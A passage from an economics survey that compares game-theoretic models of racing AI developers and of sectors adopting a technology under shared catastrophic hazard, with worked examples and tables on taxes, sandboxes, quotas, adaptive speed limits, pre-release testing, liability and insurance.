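If damages are confined to the adopting sector, a firm that bears all of them makes the same choice as the planner. This result fails when every adopter adds to a shared hazard. Suppose that the hazard rate is 0.05 times the share of sectors using the technology, and that the technology is believed to have a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. Adoption brings each firm 20 a year. After a disaster, half of the adopters would be stuck, and each stuck firm would bear its entire loss of 10,000.

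If a share x of sectors has adopted, an adopter's own expected loss is 0.1 × 0.05x × 0.5 × 10,000, or 25x a year. Firms keep adopting until this equals their gain of 20, which happens when 80 percent have adopted. But each new adopter also makes a disaster more likely for the existing adopters, which costs them another 25x in total. The planner counts both amounts and stops at 40 percent. (This compares gains and losses at one moment and leaves learning aside.)

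The outcome also depends on how much danger each successive adopter adds. In the ten-sector example, suppose that the first adopter adds a full percentage point to the yearly chance of disaster and later ones add nothing. If nobody else has adopted, a sector would gain 0.05 and expect to lose 0.10 by adopting, so it stays out. Once another sector has adopted, joining adds no risk, so it adopts too. There are now two equilibria, one in which nobody adopts and one in which everybody does, and all ten sectors prefer the first. They no longer have a reason to break an agreement to stay out, as long as each trusts the others to keep it.

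### A race that danger does not slow

Most formal models of shared danger concern the firms or states that develop a technology, not the sectors that use it. Developers often compete for a reward that goes mainly to whoever finishes first. David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models two such developers, each deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do any mental work a person can.

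Let V be the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it, p the probability that it is safe and D the loss to each player if it is not. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

leader: pV − (1 − p)D − I,

follower: −(1 − p)D.

A player expects the same loss from a catastrophe whether it leads or follows, so that loss doesn't affect its choice between the two. Each player deploys as soon as V exceeds I/p, however large the loss D is. The planner counts both players' losses and deploys only if V exceeds [I + 2(1 − p)D]/p. The table applies Tan's formulas with a 90 percent chance of safety (p = 0.9) and a deployment cost of 9 (I = 9).

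| Loss to each player, D | Players deploy if V exceeds | Leader expects a net gain if V exceeds | Planner deploys if V exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 21 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 121 | 232 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1,121 | 2,232 |

Tan calls the range between the values in the second and third columns the "suicide region", because players deploy there even though they expect to be worse off for doing so. A more dangerous technology widens this range without delaying deployment.

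Danger can even speed up deployment if each player thinks its own system is the safer one. Suppose D is 1,000 and a player puts its own chance of safety at 90 percent and its rival's at 85 percent. If it expects the rival to deploy otherwise, it would deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing, because deploying costs only 9 and reduces the expected loss from 150 to 100. This is the right decision if the rival would in fact deploy and its system is less safe. But both players may reason this way, and at most one of them can be right that its system is safer.

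The cancellation depends on what a player expects to happen if it holds back. Suppose V is 50 and D is 1,000. The expected payoff is −64 for deploying first and −100 for coming second, but both players get zero if neither deploys. A player that expected its rival to hold back would therefore hold back too. Tan assumes that the race has already begun and that the rival will accelerate by default. In an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, players first choose whether to race at all, and a large enough shared loss makes mutual restraint stable.

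The result also depends on how much the follower loses by coming second. With D at 1,000, both players would wait until V reached the planner's threshold if the follower received about 48 percent of the prize.

### Speed against safety

Developers can also choose how carefully to work. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays arrival. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending toward speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

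An invented example, much simpler than their model, shows how both results can arise. Several firms split a fixed pool of resources equally. A firm's chance of winning is proportional to what it spends on speed, and if it wins, the chance of catastrophe equals the fraction of its resources spent on speed. The winner gains 1 if there is no catastrophe, and every firm loses 1 if there is one. With n firms, each spends a fraction (n − 1)/(3n − 1) of its resources on speed in equilibrium.

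| Number of firms | Spending on speed, and chance of catastrophe | Expected payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 |
| 10 | 31% | −0.24 |

With more than three firms, every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI, but none gains by dropping out alone. With five firms, one that spent nothing on speed would have an expected payoff of −0.29 instead of −0.14, because it would give up its chance of the prize and still suffer from a rival's catastrophe. The example does not penalize delay, so a planner would spend almost everything on safety. In the full model, safety slows AGI's arrival, which gives a planner a reason to spend more on speed.

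Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that merging firms can improve welfare in some environments. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size, so a large budget is not in itself a sign of recklessness.

### Restraint when rivals can see it

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who headed Google DeepMind at the time, and Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, both said they would favor slowing down if every competitor did the same. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask why firms with such preferences might still fail to stop. In their model, two firms each advance their technology at a fixed speed until they decide, separately, to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Only the leading technology can cause a disaster,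 and only while it is advancing. A disaster ends both firms' profits, but if both firms stop before one occurs, they keep their profits and face no further danger.

A firm gains from continuing as long as the rate at which progress raises its profit exceeds the hazard. In one of the paper's examples, that rate is 80 percent for a firm level with its rival, with 30 points coming from better technology and 50 from taking the rival's customers. The hazard is 0.2e^(0.4t) at technology level t. Firms that could commit to stopping together would ignore the customers they take from each other and stop when the hazard reached 0.3, while competing firms may continue until it reaches 0.8.

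| Stopping point | Technology level | Chance of a disaster before stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms commit to stop together | 1.0 | 22% |
| Lower limit in equilibrium | 1.9 | 44% |
| Upper limit in equilibrium | 3.5 | 78% |

Competition makes a disaster far more likely here. In an equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, both firms go to the upper limit. But unlike in Tan's model, a greater danger slows the firms down. A firm that stops at the upper limit knows that its rival will see this and stop too, because it has nobody left to race against. If the hazard were 0.8 or more from the beginning, both firms would stop at once, just as they would if they could commit to stopping.

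This restraint requires each firm to learn quickly that the other has stopped. In another of their examples, the hazard is 1 per period, twice the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit. If a stop takes more than 15 periods on average to detect, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes, as it eventually must.

Firms must also believe that their rival is capable of stopping. Fudenberg and Koh allow for an irrational type of rival that never stops. For the same example, with news of a stop taking two periods on average to arrive, their formulas imply that every equilibrium ends in disaster if each firm thinks its rival is less than about 9 percent likely to be rational. Between 9 and 17 percent, the firms may either stop together or race forever. Above 17 percent, racing forever becomes less likely as this probability rises. At 50 percent, the chance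 that two rational firms never stop is at most 4.4 percent. The firms need little trust in each other because the technology is so dangerous compared with what they gain from it.

Faster news about whether a rival has stopped does not always help firms stop. If each firm believes there is an 8.3 percent chance that its rival is rational, the two can stop together when news takes three periods to arrive, but every equilibrium is a race when it takes one. With a one-period delay, a firm loses little by continuing until it learns that its rival has stopped, and if both do this, neither stops. When news takes only half a period, stopping first is worthwhile because the rival would respond so quickly.

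The effect of danger reverses if the risk persists after development ends. A firm then gains from further progress if the growth rate of its profit exceeds

(increase in the hazard) / (discount rate + existing hazard).

Suppose a firm's discount rate is 5 percent, and another step in adoption would raise its profit by 10 percent but permanently add 2 percentage points to the yearly hazard. If the existing hazard is 5 percent, profit would have to rise by 20 percent to offset the added hazard, so the firm stops. If the existing hazard is 35 percent, a 5 percent rise would be enough, so the firm continues, because it expects to lose its future profits soon anyway. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect.

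### When firms can slow down without stopping

The second paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), lets firms change their speed of development at any time. Safety improves on its own at a fraction g of the maximum speed. Development carries no risk while the leading technology stays within what safety measures can handle, but a hazard appears once it moves ahead of them. Firms can race at full speed or keep pace with safety.

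A firm's own full-speed progress raises its profit at rate a, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate b. Slowing down alone reduces a firm's profit growth by (1 − g)a. If both firms slow down, each also loses less to its rival's progress, so the reduction is only (1 − g)(a − b). These two amounts are the cutoffs in the paper's main theorem. Below the lower cutoff, firms race. Between the two, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above the higher cutoff, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing all the time is not.

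For a new example, suppose a is 8 percent a year, b is 5 percent, the discount rate is 10 percent and g is one half. The cutoffs are then hazards of 1.5 and 4 percent a year. The table shows the value of each path, as a multiple of current yearly profit, for a firm that starts level with its rival and with safety.

| Yearly hazard when technology is ahead of safety | Both race | Both keep pace with safety | Equilibrium |
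|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.5 | 11.8 | Racing |
| 3% | 10.0 | 11.8 | Racing or pacing |
| 5% | 8.3 | 11.8 | Pacing |

At a hazard of 3 percent, both firms prefer pacing (keeping pace with safety), but neither would slow down against a rival that always races. At 1 percent, both prefer to race, so they would not choose pacing even if they could sign a binding agreement. The firms count only their own lost profits. A planner who also counted deaths or damage outside the industry might want them to slow down, but because of that harm rather than the rivalry between the firms.

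Restraint is also harder to start late. At a hazard of 3 percent, two evenly matched firms that are already ahead of safety would pause for up to about 4.4 years to let it catch up. If catching up would take longer, they would rather keep racing and accept the danger.

Secrecy weakens restraint because a firm can build a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh analyze a fixed delay between developing a system and deploying it publicly. In the example above, their formula implies that pacing is no longer an equilibrium if this delay exceeds about 2.6 years at a hazard of 2 percent, or 10 years at 3 percent. Above 4 percent, pacing is an equilibrium for any delay.

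### How much of the speed comes from the race

Developers' disregard for the harm to others and their desire to finish before rivals both push them to go too fast. Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* tries to separate these two effects. In its model, each of N laboratories chooses what share of its computing power to use for building stronger models. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the future profits of all. Finishing earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

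Slowing down gives safety research more time, so an extra month usually lowers the total hazard. A common rule that maximized the laboratories' joint profits would accept another month of delay if it lowered the hazard by at least r, the monthly discount rate. A racing laboratory requires a reduction of

Nr + k(N − 1)s,

where k measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early and s is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three laboratories, the common rule requires 0.25 percentage points per month and a racing laboratory about 8.3. Of those 8.3 points, 0.25 come from discounting, 0.5 from ignoring the risk to the others and 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

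| Case | Computing power spent on stronger models | Months of rapid progress | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four laboratories racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three, with a prize that does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between three racing laboratories and the common rule, but that figure depends on the model's assumptions and on the order of the changes. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would spend 50 percent of their computing power on stronger models. The contest therefore accounts for whatever the other forces cannot explain. If laboratories first counted all the harm from their own research, removing the contest would then close only 39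 percent of the gap. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 percent instead of 75, the 91 and 39 percent would fall to 69 and 20 percent.

In the calibration, one laboratory's restraint has more effect than in the ten-sector example. If one of the three laboratories adopts the common rule's pace, the other two cut their share from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is only about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

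More competitors do not always make each laboratory race harder. The table holds total hazard at a given speed constant regardless of the number of laboratories, so each laboratory's share shrinks as others enter. If each laboratory instead adds a fixed hazard, competitive pressure peaks at three laboratories and then declines. In Gan's calculations, total risk still rises as the number of laboratories increases from one to five, because each newcomer adds its own hazard.

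### When competition does not add risk

Competing laboratories need not race if none can get ahead. In Gan's model, laboratories that publish all their findings immediately slow to the pace they would keep under the common rule. Each laboratory's research then advances all of them equally, so it brings no competitive advantage. It also raises the hazard of the shared technology, so each laboratory weighs benefit and danger in the same proportion as the industry as a whole. Delayed publication or private research would restore part of the race, and foreign rivals would also learn from the published findings.

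Competition also does not explain risk that would remain at a slower pace. In Gan's calibration, if safety research produced nothing, slowing down would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems. Racing laboratories would then not slow down, and a common rule would not require them to.

A shared hazard can even make adoption too slow if the technology reduces it. Suppose each of the ten sectors could buy software that lowers the yearly chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points, at a net cost of 0.05 a year. A sector would pay 0.05 for a benefit to itself of 0.01, so none would buy it. The planner would have all ten buy it, because together they would spend 0.5 a year and avoid an expected loss of 1.0.

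Competition therefore does not always lead to too much risk, even when all firms share one danger. It is most likely to do so when firms lose a lot by coming second, they cannot see or trust each other's restraint, and waiting would make the technology safer. Removing competition would not guarantee the planner's choice, because a single developer can still ignore the harm to everyone outside the firm.

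### From a few developers to many adopters

Adopting sectors neglect harm to others, just as developers do. But adopters have a reason to race only where they compete with each other. A bank may lose customers to a bank that adopts sooner, but not to a hospital. Adopters within a sector can therefore both race and neglect the shared harm, while only the neglect applies between unrelated sectors.

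Mutual restraint carries over least well to a market with many small adopters. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm slows down partly because its one rival will notice and respond, but a small business that stops using a technology has no such effect on thousands of others. The danger may also be of a different kind, with every use adding some risk, as in the first version of the ten-sector example. A small adopter then has almost no reason to hold back, even when the total danger is high.

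In *Cognitive Debt*, Meng (2026) applies this reasoning to people who let AI do their thinking. They produce more today but gradually lose the ability to work without AI or check its results. Meng defines cognitive debt as the stock of AI-assisted work that people could not reproduce, check or correct themselves. A crisis, such as a widespread AI failure, becomes more likely as this debt grows relative to people's unaided abilities. The model has a continuum of users, so each user has a negligible effect on the probability of a crisis and ignores it, even though their combined choices determine that probability.

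The argument holds for people with given skills and debts, because a planner would count the increase in everybody's risk and have them use AI less. Meng also concludes that use exceeds the planner's level at every date, but the proof does not establish this. The planner's path preserves people's skills, and skilled people gain more from AI in this model, so the planner might later have them use it more than they would in equilibrium, where their skills have eroded. Meng also includes an "arms race" in which people use AI to avoid falling behind the average. But the planner's objective contains no penalty for falling behind, and nobody incurs one when all users behave alike, so that part of the argument does not follow from the model as written.

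Meng's users also misjudge the danger. They lower their estimate of the risk after every period without a crisis, even though their growing dependence raises the true risk. If their estimate started at 30 percent and fell by a twentieth of its value each period, it would be 11 percent after 20 periods without a crisis.

Shared hazard therefore makes a period without disasters harder to interpret, even for people who update their beliefs correctly. If the hazard rate were 0.05 times the share of sectors using the technology, and only a tenth of sectors had used it during 20 years without a disaster, a 20 percent belief that the technology is dangerous should fall only to 18.4 percent, compared with 8.4 percent in Acemoglu and Lensman's baseline.

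## Taxes, sandboxes, speed limits and liability

Firms in Acemoglu and Lensman's equilibrium adopt too early because each ignores part of the harm it would cause after a disaster. A regulator can charge them for that harm in advance, make them wait until a set date, or make them pay afterwards. Some of these policies can only slow adoption, while others can also change which sectors adopt first. The policies also differ greatly in what the regulator needs to know.

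### A separate tax for each sector

A use tax is a yearly charge on a firm that uses the new technology before any disaster. The charge calculated earlier, which leads the firm to the planner's choice, has a simpler form when there are no benefits to others. It is just the expected harm that the firm would otherwise ignore:

τ_i = μλη_i (δ_i − γ_i)Q_N/(ρ − g_N).

In the earlier example of a sector with social damages of 4 and private damages of 2, a firm stuck after a disaster would do harm of 2Q_N a year that it did not bear. Q_N is the firm's output with the new technology. With growth of 2.6 percent, that harm has a present value of 143Q_N. At the initial belief of 20 percent, the chance per year that a disaster strikes and leaves the firm stuck is 0.5 percent, so the tax starts at 71 percent of Q_N. With growth of 3.8 percent, the present value is 1,000Q_N and the tax starts at 500 percent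 of Q_N.

No firm would pay a 500 percent tax, but none would want to adopt that early even without the tax. The tax changes a firm's decision only between the date when the firm would adopt without it and the date when the planner would adopt.

| Growth of the new technology | Tax at the start | Years in which the tax holds the firm back | Tax during those years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 71% of output | 29 to 40 | Falls from 20% to 12% |
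| 3.8% | 500% of output | 37 to 54 | Falls from 93% to 41% |

The tax grows at the rate

g_N − λ(1 − μ).

Better technology raises the tax, because a disaster would do more harm, while years without a disaster lower it. In the example with growth of 2.6 percent, the tax falls by 1.4 percent a year at first and by almost 2.4 percent a year later. Acemoglu and Lensman show that it eventually falls to zero if and only if λ exceeds g_N, so that confidence grows faster than the potential harm. If λ were only 0.02, the tax would rise by 0.6 percent a year in the long run, although it would still shrink as a share of the firm's output. The tax can also rise first and fall later, as it does with λ at 0.05 and growth of 3.8 percent if the initial belief is above 24 percent.

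Sector-specific taxes correct both the speed and the order of adoption. The tax formula contains neither α_i nor Q_O, so the regulator does not need to know how much a firm would gain from the new technology. A ban that ended on the planner's date would produce the same adoption in this model, but the regulator would need that information to choose the date.

The regulator has to know how much harm each sector would do and how much of it the firm would bear. The tax is also very sensitive to the technology's growth rate when that rate is close to the discount rate. If the technology grew at 3.9 percent instead of 3.8 percent, the tax would double.

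### One tax for every sector

A single tax τ for all adopters would require less information. If α and η are the same in every sector, firm i then adopts when

γ_i < L − τ(ρ − g_N)/(μληQ_N).

The tax lowers the right side by the same amount for every firm. It can delay adoption but cannot change the order in which firms adopt, so those with low private damages still adopt first.

If damages are positively affiliated, the order is already right. The sector that the planner is about to add has social damages of L and private damages of κ(L), so the correct tax is

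τ = μλη[L − κ(L)]Q_N/(ρ − g_N).

This is the sector-specific tax for the next sector to adopt the technology. The table shows both taxes applied to the square-root example, with growth of 2.6 percent.

| Year | Single tax, share of output | Sector-specific tax on the most harmful sector (δ = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0% | 41.6% |
| 25 | 3.7% | 33.0% |
| 30 | 6.5% | 26.1% |
| 35 | 9.3% | 20.5% |
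| 40 | 12.1% | 16.2% |

The sector-specific tax falls as people become less worried about a disaster, but the single tax rises because the next sector to adopt is more harmful than the last and its firms ignore more of the harm. A regulator who cut the single tax each year because no disaster had happened would let the most dangerous sectors in too early.

A single tax can reproduce the planner's path from every starting point only if damages are positively affiliated. Under a single tax, firms that adopt on the same date must have the same private damages, and later adopters must have higher ones. On the planner's path, later adopters also have higher social damages. Both can be true only if social and private damages rise together.

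If damages are negatively affiliated, the best single tax keeps everyone out until a certain date and then lets everyone in. In economy B from the earlier example, the hospital, the bank and the social media company have social damages of 2.5, 3.5 and 5 but private damages of 2.4, 1.8 and 1.2. Any tax low enough to admit the hospital also admits the other two, so the planner must either admit all three or leave out the hospital, which is the least harmful. Admitting all three is worthwhile once L exceeds their average social damages of 3.67, shortly after year 38. The regulator must therefore hold the tax at about 16 percent of output or more until that date, then immediately cut it to 8 percent or less.

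Most economies probably lie between these two cases. For them, Acemoglu and Lensman show that the regulator should look at the average social damages of firms at each level of private damages. If that average rises with private damages, a single tax can usefully admit some firms before others, though it will admit a few at the wrong time.

### Changing the order with a sandbox

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a sandbox lets sectors with social damages below a cutoff adopt freely and bans the others from using the technology until a set date. This can make a harmful sector that would otherwise adopt first adopt last. Outside the model, the term usually means nearly the opposite, a supervised space where firms test risky products on a limited number of customers.

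The next table compares policies in economies A and B, which differ only in that private damages rise with social damages in A. Losses are present values on the same scale as before.

| Policy | Loss in economy A | Loss in economy B |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 170 | 350 |
| Best single tax | 0 | 21 |
| Best sandbox | 21 | 6 |
| Separate tax for each sector | 0 | 0 |

In economy B, the best sandbox lets the hospital decide for itself and holds the bank and the social media company back until about year 40 or 41. In economy A, the hospital would adopt 11 years too early if it could decide for itself, so the best sandbox includes nobody and all three are banned until year 38. The single tax does better in economy A, and the sandbox does better in economy B. The single tax still removes 94 percent of the loss in economy B, because most of that loss comes from the social media company's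 very early adoption, which the tax prevents by delaying everyone.

Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some sandbox always beats no regulation, provided that every firm ignores at least some of its harm. A ban on the sectors above the cutoff changes nothing if it ends on the day when the first of them would have adopted anyway. Extending it by a week delays only the firm that was about to adopt. That firm's gain only just covers the harm it would bear itself, and society would bear more, so society is better off if the firm waits. Lengthening the ban therefore helps at first, and the regulator should keep extending it until the output lost in the safer restricted sectors outweighs the harm prevented in the others.

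The proof shows that a good sandbox exists, but a regulator may not find it. In economy B, a ban on all three sectors would be as bad as no regulation if it lasted until about year 60. To choose a good end date, the regulator needs to know the damages and the gains.

Firms may also find ways around the ban. A social media company could hire an advertising agency in an unrestricted sector to write its posts. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) lists circumvention and backlash among the reactions regulators of new technology should plan for, and recommends periodic review as the default. Acemoglu and Lensman favor combining a sandbox with a tax, which can spread out adoption among the sectors on each side of the cutoff if their private and social damages rise together.

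### When the developer knows more than the regulator

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the regulator knows as much about the danger as any firm. In practice, a developer may not tell the government what it learns about its technology, and the government may not know how quickly the developer is learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for policies that give the highest social payoff in the worst case in this situation.

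In *Robust Technology Regulation*, a developer decides how far to take a technology and learns only by developing it further. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a fixed entry fee combined with a hard quota gives the best guarantee across all the ways the developer might learn. After paying the fee, the developer can develop the technology up to the quota at no extra charge but may not go beyond it.

An example based on one of theirs shows why. Suppose a technology has an 80 percent chance of being safe. If it is safe, each unit of development gives the developer a gain of 1 and the rest of society a gain of 1. If it is harmful, each loses 1 per unit, and society also loses the square of the number of units. At 80 percent, society would stop at 1.5 units if it considered only its own payoff, and the developer, considering only its own, would never stop. Their combined payoff is highest at 3 units,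 so the quota is 3. The fee is 1.8, which is all the developer expects to gain from the quota if it learns nothing. Society then expects a payoff of at least 1.8, including the fee, whatever the developer learns.

A tax on each unit can fail badly. A tax of 0.7 per unit would keep this developer out, since it expects to gain only 0.6. But suppose an early test has a one in nine chance of showing that the technology is harmful, and the test finds no harm. The developer's confidence that the technology is safe rises to 90 percent, and its expected gain before tax rises to 0.8 per unit. This is more than the tax, so it develops as far as it can. If the technical limit is 100 units, society's expected loss is 850 even after counting the tax revenue.

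The fee and the quota avoid this in different ways. The fee does not depend on how far development goes, so it neither discourages nor rewards further development. The developer is always more eager to continue than society, so if bad news makes the developer want to stop, society wants it to stop too. The quota blocks development after mildly good news, which may be enough to persuade the developer to continue but not enough for society. However, it also blocks development that both would want after very good news. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that if the regulator learns too, it should adjust the quota as its own belief changes, but not in response to the developer's assurances.

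This first theorem assumes that the regulator knows the developer's payoffs. An extension covers a regulator who knows only a range of possible payoffs, and it uses a different fee and quota.

Their 2026 paper adds learning by waiting and replaces the quota with an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may have advanced by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled development itself, using only its own information.

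Suppose society's payoffs are as in the example above, without the fee. There are two years, and a laboratory will reveal after the first whether the technology is harmful. Development is irreversible, and the technical limit is 10 units. Without the laboratory, the cap would be 1.5 units in both years. With it, the cap is 0.5 units in the first year, then rises to 10 if the technology is found harmless and stays at 0.5 if it is found harmful. The prospect of information thus lowers the first-year cap, which is consistent with the older literature on irreversible investment.

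Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy gives a better guarantee than the speed limit across all the ways the developer might learn and a wide range of preferences. If the developer knows nothing extra, the speed limit works as well as if the regulator controlled the technology directly, which is the best the regulator can do. If the developer knows more, it departs from the limit only by going slower, which leaves society at least as well off on average.

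Their second theorem shows that, if there are finitely many levels of development, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator never has reason to abandon later. Other policies with the same guarantee may reward the developer for going all the way to the limit. Once development is under way, the regulator would do better to drop that reward, since the developer would then be more willing to stop early. A government that cannot bind its successors should therefore prefer the adaptive speed limit without a reward.

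Both policies correct the speed of adoption but not its order, because the model has one technology and no sectors. The regulator also has to measure how far the technology has gone, and a cap can't help if spillovers make a firm move too slowly. The theorems rank policies by their worst case, so a regulator with good information about how firms learn might do better on average with a different policy.

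### Testing before release

A developer may also sincerely disagree with the regulator about the danger. Suppose that releasing a product earns its developer 5, and that society thinks the product has a 10 percent chance of doing harm of 100. Society then expects harm of 10, which exceeds the gain, and would keep the product off the market. If the developer thinks the chance is 1 percent, it expects to pay only 1 even when it is liable for all the harm, so it releases the product. The regulator could multiply the penalty by ten, but it would need to know what the developer believed to choose that multiple.

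The same problem affects the use tax. Suppose that in the sector with social damages of 4 and private damages of 2, the regulator starts with a belief of 20 percent and the firm with 10 percent. The tax covers the expected harm to others, based on the regulator's belief, but the firm still underestimates the harm to itself, so it adopts nearly four years too early.

Guerreiro and colleagues analyze such disagreement in a two-period model. A developer can release an algorithm to everyone or test it first on a limited group, and testing on a larger group is more likely to reveal harm. The developer is more optimistic than society, and the regulator cannot observe the developer's beliefs. In this model, taxes on expected or actual harm generally fail. Even if the regulator based the tax on its own estimate, an optimistic developer would expect testing to lower that estimate.

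In their two-stage solution, the regulator first decides whether the developer may release the algorithm or must test it. After a test, the regulator decides whether to approve a wider release or withdraw the product. They prove that the regulator can achieve the social optimum this way without knowing the developer's beliefs, because the developer no longer makes the choices that depend on them. The regulator must instead be able to judge each product, choose the size of the test and interpret the result.

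The 2026 version makes a stronger claim for regulatory approval than the November 2023 version by Guerreiro and colleagues, which found that neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough. The 2023 version recommended combining mandatory testing with liability for harm to others, which came close to the optimum when testing was cheap, even if developers' liability was limited. Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don’ts of Regulating AI* presents this combination to general readers. In the 2026 version, the regulator sets the conditions for testing and then decides on release, so it no longer has to rely on the developer's fear of a lawsuit.

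Some developers test voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a case of a firm limiting access to learn about risks first. But a developer that ignores part of the harm will generally test less often and less widely than society would want. A limited test can also miss harms that take years or mass adoption to appear.

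### Liability and insurance

Liability makes firms pay for harm after it happens. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, full liability raises γ_i to δ_i in every sector, which corrects the speed and order of adoption. The regulator need not estimate damages in advance, because courts can measure them afterward. Acemoglu and Lensman leave out taxes imposed after a disaster, partly because their analysis would be almost the same and partly because such taxes may not be credible. By then, firms that can stop using the technology will have done so, and charging the others would not change what they do.

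A more basic problem is that firms may be judgment-proof, the legal term for having too few assets to cover what they may owe. A stuck sector with damages of 4 would do harm with a present value of 286 times its yearly output, but the whole sector was worth only 50 times its yearly output before the new technology arrived.

Suppose that courts can collect at most twice a sector's output each year, with damages spread evenly from 1 to 5 as in the baseline. Firms in the least harmful quarter of sectors would pay for all the harm they cause and adopt on the planner's dates. In the other sectors, damages range from 2 to 5, but firms would all face private damages of 2. They would therefore adopt together in year 29, although the planner would spread their adoption over the next 14 years.

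Compulsory insurance is one possible remedy. Suppose a firm with assets of 1,000 has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a loss of 10,000. A precaution that costs 20 a year would halve that chance. The precaution would save society 50 a year on average but the firm only 5, so the firm would not take it. If the law requires the firm to insure the full loss, a fair premium is 100 a year without the precaution and 50 with it. The firm then saves 30 a year by taking the precaution, after paying for it.

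This works only if the insurer can tell whether the firm has taken the precaution. If it cannot, the premium is the same with or without the precaution, and the firm has even less reason for care than before, since the insurer now covers the firm's own 1,000 as well. Economists call this moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects cases of insurers that enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, and others in which insurers underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. Trout concludes that insurance is most likely to reduce harm overall for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than a firm's customers, because ordinary market pressure does little to prevent those.

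Trout recommends a narrow mandate for frontier AI (the most advanced models), requiring a few large developers to insure against catastrophic risks, ideally through one specialized mutual insurer that they owned together. The law would bar a developer from insuring itself through a wholly owned subsidiary. A single insurer could inspect every developer without fear of losing customers to a more lenient rival, but the regulator would depend heavily on the insurer's competence. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he states that it did not fund the research.

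Private insurers may not want to cover AI. Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers have tried to exclude it from the liabilities they cover for companies. And no insurer could pay for a disaster on the scale of the $33 trillion loss that Jones's figures imply for a 1 percent risk of extinction. For such risks, an insurer could still inspect and refuse coverage, but the payment itself would not restrain anyone.

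### A cap on risk and a cap on delay

A government that fears a catastrophe and a foreign rival may want to limit the danger without falling far behind. Gan asks whether it can promise both to keep the monthly hazard of catastrophe below a ceiling and to complete every stage of development by a deadline. The answer depends on how productive safety research is, which is unknown.

In Gan's scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed and may be delayed by at most 12 months. The three companies' combined hazard may not exceed about 0.049 a month. Without safety research, merely operating the final model would create a hazard 57 times that limit, so research must halve the hazard almost six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes, and the whole task takes 17.2 months, which is within the 30 months available. If safety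 research were less than 57 percent as productive as he assumes, no policy could meet both limits.

Building the models also takes computing power, so Gan constructs a plan that allows for this. The laboratory does only safety research for the first 12 months, then develops its models at the original pace, a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so development takes one eighth of the total instead of one half, and the rest goes to safety. The plan satisfies both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as he assumes. Between 57 and 69 percent, it is unknown whether any policy would work.

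At 69 percent, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Customers get no service for 30 months, so they lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the assumed level, a milder plan would reduce that value by only 4.1 percent and leave a similar risk. Better evidence about safety research therefore lets the regulator provide the same guarantee with a smaller loss to customers.

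Both plans assume that what researchers learn from early models still protects people from later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless, the first plan would require more than twice the theoretical minimum productivity. The ceiling alone also provides less protection than it seems to, since a hazard that stayed at the ceiling for 30 months would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe.

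Rules that fix how a laboratory divides its computing power make the dates predictable, but the risk depends on how well safety research works. One such rule in Gan's scenario limits research on stronger models to 7.7 percent of computing power and reserves 25 percent for safety. If safety research were useless, this rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models would operate for longer. Under a hazard ceiling, weak safety research would lengthen the delay instead. If safety research were half as productive as assumed, Gan's version of the ceiling would cause a delay of 25 months, twice what the deadline allows.

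### How the law compares at the end of 2026

Many of the rules in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, depend on how AI is used, as sandbox rules do. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes critical infrastructure, education, hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices can also count as high-risk. The Act allows these uses on conditions that include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These conditions raise the cost of adoption in the listed sectors, so they work more like a sector-specific tax than a ban with an end date.

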